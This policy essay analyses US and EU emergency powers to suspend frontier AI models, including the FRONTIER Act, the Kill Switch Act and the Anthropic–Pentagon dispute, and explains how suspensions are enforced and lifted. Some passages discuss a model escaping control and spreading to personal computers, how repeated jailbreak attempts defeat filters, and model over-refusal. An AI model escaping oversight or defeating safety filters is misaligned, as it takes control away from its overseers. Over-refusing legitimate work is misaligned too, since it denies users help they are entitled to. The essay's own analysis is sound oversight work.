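When a model helps someone with one of the weapons listed in the FRONTIER Act, the bill applies whether or not the developer intended that help. This fills a gap, because American criminal law already forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation to make a biological weapon, but a developer does not know what each of its millions of users is trying to do.

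Cyber weapons are the easiest to test. An official can ask the model for an attack and run the result against a spare computer. For biological weapons, researchers can give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare their performance. They can't ask either group to make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. An official then has to infer a danger of mass death from success at those tasks, though a real attacker would also need materials, equipment and luck. The bill makes it easier to link the harm to the model by requiring only that the model "materially contribute" to it.

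However, the bill does not cover some dangerous tools. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for poisons. It produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. An emergency order could not apply to such a system, because it is not a general-purpose model and would need far less computing power than the bill's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues would leave these specialised systems to more targeted laws.

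The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Commerce Secretary could not shut down a model because the Pentagon was lawfully using it to choose targets. This exclusion is sensible, since otherwise a trade official could veto a military operation. But if the developer also sold the model to the public, the Secretary could still act on the danger from those users.

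The exclusion does not mention foreign armies, but an order would still need one of the listed routes, and ordinary missiles and guns are not among the listed weapons. A weapon that chose its own targets might fit the route for a model that acts without human oversight and does something that would be murder if a person did it. Lawfully killing an enemy in war is not murder, so that route would cover a massacre of civilians but not ordinary combat.

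A company needs a licence from the State Department to export a product designed for military use. The department's rules let it suspend that licence without notice when it thinks this would further world peace, national security or foreign policy. This is about as broad as a harm-based ground can be, but it does not cover domestic sales.

If people object to lawful military sales, Congress can change the rules on what the armed forces may buy. Neither their objection nor a dispute over contract terms, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, shows that a model is dangerous.

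### Can an official act on plans alone?

Suppose Ardley announces that next month it will start training a successor that it expects to be ten times better at finding software flaws. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would probably fail, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the successor does not exist yet. Ardley could make the same argument about a half-finished model still below that figure. The government would reply that the Secretary can suspend "development", which must mean stopping a model before it is complete, and that the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun training. That reply is fair only once training has started.

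A plan to release a finished model is different. If tests show that the model gives serious help with a weapon, and the developer intends to publish the weights on Friday, the danger is "impending" in the ordinary sense. The Secretary would rely on the test results as evidence of the danger, and on the plan only to show how little time was left.

European law sometimes lets officials act earlier, under the precautionary principle. This principle concerns how certain officials must be that harm will come at all, whereas an imminence test mainly concerns how soon it may come. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer was the only maker of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU withdrew the licence for this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant, pass the resistance on to people and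 make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this was happening, and the EU's own expert committee had advised that the product posed no immediate risk to people in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

Pfizer lost. The EU's Court of First Instance held that officials need not wait until a risk is fully proved. But it also set limits:

1. Officials cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. They need scientific evidence, even if it is incomplete.
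2. Experts must first carry out as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow.
3. Officials can reject their experts' conclusion, but must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.
4. They cannot demand that a product carry no risk whatsoever.

Under these rules Ardley's announcement would not be enough either, because it is a company's promotional claim about a model nobody has tested. The case for acting would be stronger if each of Ardley's last three models had found many more flaws than the one before, and independent experts expected the trend to continue. Even then, making Ardley test the successor halfway through training would probably be more proportionate than a ban. The Commission also could not use *Pfizer* to avoid the AI Act's requirement of a "serious and substantiated concern".

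American courts have been more demanding. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court threw out a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes cancer, because the agency had not first found a significant risk at the existing level. Under the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The case concerned one workplace safety statute, and Congress can set a lower threshold for AI. But an official estimating the risk from an untrained model has no equivalent of the measurable doses and decades of medical records available for benzene.

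Precaution also carries a risk that the *Pfizer* judges did not face. Virginiamycin helped farm animals put on weight a little faster, whereas Ardley's successor might help hospitals repair their software before criminals broke in. Delaying it could cause some of the harm that officials wanted to prevent. For AI, the precautionary principle is therefore probably best used to justify early testing and small restrictions, with shutdowns reserved for cases with direct evidence of danger.

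### Why vague grounds invite lawsuits

A statute that let officials suspend any model that "threatens human sovereignty" would give a developer several grounds to sue. In American law, due process requires rules clear enough for people to know what they must do and for officials to apply them consistently. Courts are usually stricter about this with criminal laws than with business regulation, but businesses sometimes win. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. Fox had not been fined, but the finding could have counted against it when it renewed its licences.

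An emergency order is somewhat easier to defend than a penalty for past conduct, because the developer learns from the order what to stop and breaks the law only by disobeying it. Vague grounds are more of a problem when the official chooses which developer to suspend. If five models have the same ability and the official suspends one, a judge applying a vague ground cannot tell whether the choice was honest. US judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute, so they may decide months later that the words meant something narrower than the official thought. In Europe, a law that restricts property must be clear enough for its effects to be foreseeable.

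The Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework it reviewed used "severe risk" as the basis for its testing, whistleblower and liability rules without defining the term, though it sounds more precise than "human sovereignty". The institute also notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies had to report.

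Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal as covering "scheming behavior" and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition. These terms are vague, which may be acceptable for deciding what a testing programme should study, but they would be a very weak basis for turning off a model that millions of people use.

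It also helps if emergency orders use terms that developers already know. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines "catastrophic risk" in almost the same way as the FRONTIER Act.

### Which laws reach which harm?

In the table, the "emergency bills" are the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft. They would allow orders to stop or restrict a model whose developer needs no licence.

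| Harm | American emergency bills | Other laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control | All three, but the Kill Switch Act only after an incident, and the other two only if the danger is large enough | EU AI Act, as a systemic risk |
| Manipulation that weakens personal autonomy | None | EU AI Act's ban on some harmful manipulation |
| A state's dependence on foreign AI | None | None directly; Britain's proposed vendor-related directions cover risks to national security |
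| Invasion of privacy | None covers it as such; a leak would matter only if it also caused one of the harms they list | GDPR Articles 58 and 66 |
| Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft for biological weapons; the Kill Switch Act at most after an incident | EU AI Act; US export law, except for radiological weapons |
| Help with a cyberattack | FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft; the Kill Switch Act at most after an incident | EU AI Act; US export law, on a disputed reading |
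| Lawful use by the US armed forces | Excluded from the FRONTIER Act | The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems |
| Sale of a military model to a foreign army | Usually none | US arms-export rules, which can suspend a licence |

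## How do free speech and protection from political retaliation limit the power?

Even if a statute defines the harm precisely, an order under it can violate the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A developer might argue that its model is speech, so the order is censorship. It might also argue that the government is punishing it for something it said. The second argument is probably the bigger threat to the order, because a chief executive's criticism of the president is certainly speech, while courts have not settled whether a model is.

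### Licences and censorship

A prior restraint bans speech before it occurs, rather than penalising it afterwards. American judges presume that such bans are unlawful. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It lost because it could not meet the heavy burden of justifying a ban, which one justice described as showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher discuss a rare exception from 1979, when a federal court barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

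A licensing scheme for speech is also a prior restraint, because an official can refuse permission before anyone has heard the speech. Courts accept some of these schemes if they have the right safeguards, which come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

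- The censor must go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit.
- The court must decide promptly.

Mark and Scher also list clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, which other cases require.

If a model counts as speech, the FRONTIER Act bill might fail this test, because a developer could wait 45 days for ordinary judicial review and would then have to bring the case itself. Anthropic's draft would do better, since the government would have to ask a judge first. But a licensing scheme doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards if it has nothing to do with what people say. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large park events without those safeguards, because the city applied the same rules whatever the organisers planned to say.

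### Is a model speech?

*Bernstein v. Department of State* is the case most often cited for the view that software is speech. As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. Three years later an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and let nobody challenge a refusal in court.

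The decision has little authority today because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The panel had also stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. Other courts have since treated code as partly speech and partly a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the judges accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order keeping it off a website because the order targeted what the program did.

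Mark and Scher would divide a model into parts:

- The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running it, because engineers write them in readable text and discuss them with each other.
- It probably doesn't protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one.
- It probably protects the outputs as the speech of the person using the model, but not as the speech of the model itself.

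The argument for treating weights differently because nobody can read them is incomplete. Nobody can read the grooves of a record either, but banning one singer's records would still be censorship. A better reason is that a record carries a message somebody chose to send, while a model's weights can produce millions of messages the developer never thought of.

The contrary view is that a model is a functional product, and that producing words doesn't exempt it from safety law. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. The building's plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but the First Amendment doesn't protect its functional parts, such as fire exits. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida moved towards the product view in a mother's lawsuit over a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. At that early stage, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech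 and allowed the mother to argue that the app was a defective product.

The product view fits the dangerous part of Ardley's model quite well, because working attack code affects a computer whether or not anyone reads it. But the model also writes essays and campaign speeches, and suspending it would stop those too.

A court might assume, without deciding, that a model is speech and ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025 when it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. That case was easier for the government because it could justify the law by pointing to China's access to users' data, regardless of what the videos contained.

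An order about cyberattacks could be harder to separate from content, because officials would be judging the text the model produces. If a court called the order content-based, the government would need a compelling reason for it and would have to fit the order closely to that reason. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack. They expect a case about help with biological weapons to fit this precedent better than one about loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

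### Publishing weights and selling access

An order against openly releasing a model's weights looks more like censorship than an order against a paid service. The developer wants to give everyone a copy, often with code and a research paper, and the government has to act before publication because it can't recall the copies afterwards. It was in a similar position in 1979, when it tried to stop The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A careful order would cover the weights but not the paper.

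Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval rules for both open releases and paid access as a licensing scheme. But they warn that an outright ban would be closer to classic censorship. An emergency order against an unlicensed developer that wants to publish its weights would look much more like a ban than a licensing scheme.

A paid service is easier to restrict. The developer can restore it after a fix, and customers can usually write with another model in the meantime. The regulator can order a filter against attack code and leave everything else running. But customers may have their own free-speech claims, since they use the model to write. A newspaper that relied on Ardley's model could therefore sue even if Ardley preferred to negotiate.

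### Threatening a critic's business

A regulator with full legal authority can still break the law by using it to punish speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York, made an improper offer to executives at the insurance market Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting in Florida. She allegedly told them she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group, but they can't threaten its business partners to punish or suppress its views.

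Some of the insurance was illegal in New York, and the Court said that Vullo could pursue those violations but could not use them as leverage against the NRA's advocacy. By the same reasoning, a real danger would not excuse an AI regulator whose purpose was to silence a developer. The regulator might break the rule without signing an order. For example, it could hint to the company that rents servers to Ardley that the company's own permits would go through faster if it dropped Ardley as a customer.

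AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that a developer claiming retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the harm it suffered. Even then, the government can usually win by proving that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic made this claim in 2026. The Pentagon wanted the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating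 the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation is dated 3 March.

The designation excluded Anthropic from defence work but did not suspend a licence or take Claude off the public market. Even so, Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth relied on two statutes. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue both there and in California, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains.

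The Pentagon argued that it could not trust a supplier that might limit its software during a war. It cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and a question that an Anthropic executive had reportedly asked about a military operation. Anthropic answered that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that the company could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic also said officials were punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

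Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August, finding unlawful retaliation and a breach of due process. She also upheld Anthropic's claim under section 558, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. She relied heavily on a four-page Pentagon memo, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also didn't suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, and the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

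On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national security threat.

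| | California ruling, 27 August | Washington ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the armed forces title | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was about a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
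| Result | A permanent injunction against this designation and the wider bans | The exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible because the definitions differ. The conclusions about speech are harder to reconcile, since both cases arose from the same dispute. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth announced that a caterer with one military contract could not use Claude in its own office. The Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*. Judge Lin was also ruling on those wider bans, which made her finding of retaliation easier to reach. But the memo's complaint about the press is difficult to explain on either account.

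Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending at the start of December, with one designation in force and the other blocked.

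### Telling a safety order from a punishment

Congress could make political punishment harder to disguise by adding safeguards to an emergency power. The Pentagon case shows how some of these safeguards work in practice, because section 3252 already required written findings and notice to Congress.

Hegseth had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He did so, but the record did not show which other measures he had considered. Michael's memo was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. The paperwork was still useful because the remark about the press became important evidence against the government, but the next official will know to leave such a remark out. A better rule would require the official to sign a document containing the evidence as well as the conclusion before the order takes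 effect.

A published test would give everyone a standard set before the dispute began. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new Claude model, but Michael did not explain in his memo why those tests were inadequate. An AI regulator could publish its method and pass mark while keeping the exact questions secret, so that criminals could not copy them and developers could not train their models to pass. It would also need some freedom to act on a danger that no existing test covers, as in Ardley's case, and could publish a new test for that danger once it was safe to do so.

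Equal treatment is probably the hardest safeguard to fake. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left it relying mainly on distrust of the company. The Supreme Court used a similar comparison for arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), holding that people arrested with probable cause usually can't claim retaliation unless police typically don't arrest others for the same conduct. An AI law could require the regulator to run the same test on comparable models within a week of an order. An outside laboratory should choose the models, because an official could otherwise decide that a friendly company's model was not comparable.

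Reports to Congress are a weaker check. Hegseth wrote to the relevant committees, but his letters did not describe any less intrusive measures either, and the designation went ahead. Legislators from the president's party may not want to ask questions. A report still creates a dated record that a court can later compare with the government's account.

Independent review does the most to protect a developer, but it can be slow and deferential. Judge Lin issued a first, temporary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Washington court took 200 days to decide, even on an expedited schedule, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In April it had refused to pause the exclusion while the case was pending.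 It described the potential harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reports. An AI law could have independent testers check the danger and judges examine the government's motive.

Suppose Ardley's chief executive criticises the president on television, and a week later Ardley reports that its model can help with cyberattacks. If the regulator suspends the model that day, Ardley would probably lose a retaliation case, because the regulator has test results that Ardley itself confirmed and can show that it would have acted without the interview. Ardley's case would be much stronger if the regulator had known about the danger for six weeks and acted the morning after the interview, or if it suspended all of Ardley's models and ignored a rival with the same flaw.

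### Could the safeguards make the power useless?

The obvious objection is that an emergency power is useless if officials must complete a legal file before acting. Testing five rival models, consulting outside experts and waiting for a judge might take two weeks, while a criminal could misuse Ardley's model in an afternoon. Officials might also avoid the power for fear of a lawsuit over their motives, much as the DEA's lawyers reportedly became cautious about suspending drug companies.

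This is a good argument against requiring every safeguard in advance, but most of them can come later. Before issuing the order, the regulator could write one page of reasons and attach a test result that somebody else had reproduced. It could report to Congress within three days, test comparable models within a week and then defend the order before a judge. *Freedman* itself allows a brief restraint while a court decides.

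An exception for urgency can also leave the rule with little effect. Hegseth found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, although the Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court accepted that the Pentagon had failed to follow the required procedure before the exclusion, but called this a harmless error. Anthropic's request for a rehearing quotes the majority's reason, that the missing steps "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

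That reasoning is worrying because it most helps officials who had already made up their minds. Congress could prevent this in an AI law by making an emergency order lapse automatically if the regulator misses a required step, whether or not the step would have changed anything.

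## What does it take to carry out a suspension?

Suppose the regulator suspends Ardley's deployment licence, and Ardley decides to obey rather than sue. Someone still has to turn the model off everywhere it runs, and officials have to check whether it is off.

To stop training or internal use as well, the regulator would need another licence to suspend, or a power that does not depend on a licence, like the one in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act bill. The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require an emergency order to name the models it covers, describe the source of the danger with "reasonable particularity" and include a timeline for compliance. The timeline would let an official set different deadlines for different uses, such as giving Ardley an hour to cut off the public and several days to move a hospital to another system.

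### The first day

A sensible sequence would be:

1. The regulator serves the order on Ardley and sends copies to every cloud company that offers the model. Under section 8, an order would bind an outside company only if that company had "actual notice" of it and acted together with Ardley.
2. Ardley saves the weights and its records of how people used the model, so that investigators can study both.
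3. Ardley blocks new sessions, ends the open ones and stops answering requests from other companies' software. The cloud companies do the same with any copies they run.
4. Ardley tells its users what has stopped and confirms to the regulator that it has carried out the order.
5. Officials check.

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve evidence, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Homeland Security would then have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or remote data. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act includes none of these steps. It would let the Attorney General take a violator to court, but officials would have to discover the violation first.

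When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, new sessions moved to another of its models, open sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). People chatting with the model could start again with a different one, but businesses whose software specified Fable 5 by name had to change the software.

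| What may have to stop | Who can stop it | How an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Ardley, or the company that rents it servers | Try to use the model from ordinary accounts, then inspect the server records |
| Access through cloud partners | The partner, and Ardley if it controls the partner's copy | Try the partner's service as a customer and inspect its records |
| Use inside Ardley | Ardley | Inspect internal records and give employees a safe way to report violations |
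| Training runs | Ardley or the data centre | Inspect the data centre and compare its activity with what Ardley has declared |
| Modified and derived models | Whoever runs them | Examine training records and compare the models' answers with the original's |

Internal use is probably the hardest to check, because no customer would notice if it continued. But Ardley's engineers can't repair a model they aren't allowed to run, so the order should let a named team use it on machines with no internet connection. Outside testers could keep testing under an order that suspended only deployment, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes giving somebody a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

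### Repaired models and successors

Section 8 would prevent a developer from escaping an order by changing the model slightly and giving it a new name. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would cover any version made by changing the original's weights, for example by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. It would also cover a new model developed after the order arrives, if its training relies substantially on the old model's weights, outputs or internal workings.

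If Ardley's engineers remove the flaw by retraining the model, the repaired version is a modified model, so the order covers it too. Ardley would have to wait for the Secretary to lift the order before releasing the fix. The Secretary could reduce this delay by writing the order to exclude any repaired version that passes a stated test.

The rule on derived models could also block Ardley's next model if it is trained on the old one's answers. Blocking it makes sense if those answers show how to attack software, but not if they are translations of recipes. The first order should specify which projects may continue, because otherwise Ardley might have to stop all of them while its lawyers work out what "in substantial part" means.

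Under these rules, an order would bind Ardley, its affiliates and successors, and those who knowingly act with them. An unconnected university that trained its own model on Ardley's answers last year, for example, could keep using that model.

### Controls that have to exist beforehand

An official can order a partial restriction, but the developer needs the means to carry it out. Anthropic lacked the means in June 2026, so it responded to a US directive by cutting off every user. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

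The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. A cloud company that earned enough from selling access to somebody else's model could also be covered. In Ardley's case, the most useful of these controls is the ability to suspend a pattern of use, because the company could block requests that resembled the researchers' attack, whoever sent them.

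A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also lists the ability to "throttle" a model, or slow it down, but the bill's text only tells Homeland Security to consider requiring this, along with the ability to disable a single capability or move users to a backup or an earlier version. Congress should probably require the ability to disable a single capability, since without it an official might have to shut down a whole model to stop it from writing attack code. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

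All these controls depend on the company's cooperation. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work around the world, whether or not developers wanted to help. They identify three capacities:

- restricting training;
- restricting inference, which means running a finished model;
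- restricting post-training, which means changing a model after its main training.

For Ardley, inference comes first, because the finished model is already dangerous.

Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting what a data centre does, for example by switching off its chips. They give their lowest rating to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, which don't yet exist even as working prototypes. These estimates are preliminary and cover only the technology. A government that had the technology could still lack inspectors or the legal right to enter a building.

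Suspending a single developer takes much less than a global halt. If Ardley refused to obey, officials could order its data centre to cut the model off, provided they already knew which one it was. A register of large data centres and their main customers would therefore be more useful in the first hour than any new kind of chip.

### Where the order stops working

So far Ardley has kept its weights private. If it had published them, no order could recall the copies, because each one is a complete model that runs without contacting Ardley's servers. Anyone with a copy could also retrain it to remove the safeguards. Representative Lieu has accepted that his bill, as written, would not affect such models, because once a company releases the weights "people just take them" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

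An order could still have some effect. Ardley could stop distributing the weights, and a suitable law could make American websites remove them and American cloud companies refuse to run them. The largest models need expensive hardware, which many users would have to rent from a provider that could refuse them, although a well-funded criminal group could buy its own.

Barnett and colleagues discuss a similar problem, an AI system that has escaped and is spreading by itself. They think shutting it down would be fairly straightforward if it were confined to data centres. If it had reached large numbers of personal computers, they are not sure that anything would work, and they suggest research into measures such as turning off parts of the electricity grid. Because a blackout could easily hurt more people than the cyberattack, no regulator would cause one to stop people from using Ardley's model,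 so the regulator has to act before the model is published.

**National borders** also limit a suspension. An American order covers the servers Ardley controls abroad, but it can't bind an unconnected foreign company that has its own copy of the model or an equally capable one. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that during the June shutdown, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that the ban was disarming defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. Their complaint doesn't show how many customers switched, but an attacker could also have looked abroad for a substitute.

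Other governments would have to issue matching orders to close this gap, and they would want to see the evidence first. The American regulator could send its test results to foreign testing bodies on the first day and invite them to repeat the tests. It would also need the other governments' goodwill, which the June directive probably damaged by singling out foreigners. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). A country that fears Washington could cut off its access at any time has a good reason to build or buy models that are not subject to American orders.

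### Who is hurt when the model stops?

A hospital may use Ardley's model to summarise patients' records, and a shop may use it to answer customers. The most worrying loss is to security teams, because software flaws stay unfixed for longer if the people repairing them lose their best tool.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to weigh these losses before issuing an order. This is a strange omission, since elsewhere the bill has auditors assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act is a little better, since Homeland Security would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules on shutdown controls.

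A careful order could treat Ardley's customers differently:

- Members of the public lose access at once.
- Hospitals and other essential services keep the model for ten days through verified accounts, with code-writing turned off, while they move to another system.
- Vetted security teams keep full access, and Ardley monitors what they do with it.

The FAA made a similar allowance when it let 737 MAX planes already in the air finish their flights. A criminal could still steal a password. A hospital's password would be of little use to him if code-writing were turned off, but a security team's would be very valuable, so the group of security teams with access should be small. Giving everybody ten days would be a mistake, since it would tell attackers exactly how long they had left.

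Customers can also prepare for a suspension. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could interrupt a company's work unless the company has a second system ready to take over. It should test that system in advance, because another model may handle the same medical record differently. An earlier version of Ardley's model might be the easiest replacement, but it could have the same flaw.

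### When can the model come back?

The worst condition the regulator could set for lifting the suspension is that no jailbreak is possible. Testers can't prove that no jailbreak exists, however many attempts fail, so the suspension would in effect become a revocation.

In June, Anthropic said it tried to ensure that any jailbreak would either unlock very little or take a lot of resources to find, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It relied on monitoring to catch attacks that got through.

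Monitoring is important because repeated attempts can defeat even a good filter. Suppose Ardley's new filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Someone who can try 500 times has a 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If Ardley closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. With ten accounts it rises to about 40 per cent, so Ardley must also make it difficult for one person to open several.

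The regulator could set conditions like these in the original order:

- Outside testers try the original attack and close variations of it 300 times, and none succeeds.
- A second team spends a week looking for other ways to get the same help, and finds none that works reliably.
- Ardley detects a staged attack and closes the account within an hour.

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. That figure applies only to the methods they tried, which is why the second team is needed.

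Ardley could pass all of these tests by making the model refuse every question about software. Anthropic said many users already found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. The testers should therefore report how often the repaired model refuses legitimate work, so the regulator knows whether security teams can still use it.

Access to the model could be restored in stages. Section 8 would require the Secretary to lift any part of an order that was no longer needed, so verified businesses could regain access first and the public a week later. Ardley should wait for its test results before applying, because after one refusal the Secretary could summarily reject another application that offered nothing substantially new.

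Somebody will probably find another jailbreak after the model returns. Before suspending the licence again, the regulator should ask how much the new method helps an attacker, how easily other people could repeat it, and whether Ardley's monitoring caught it.
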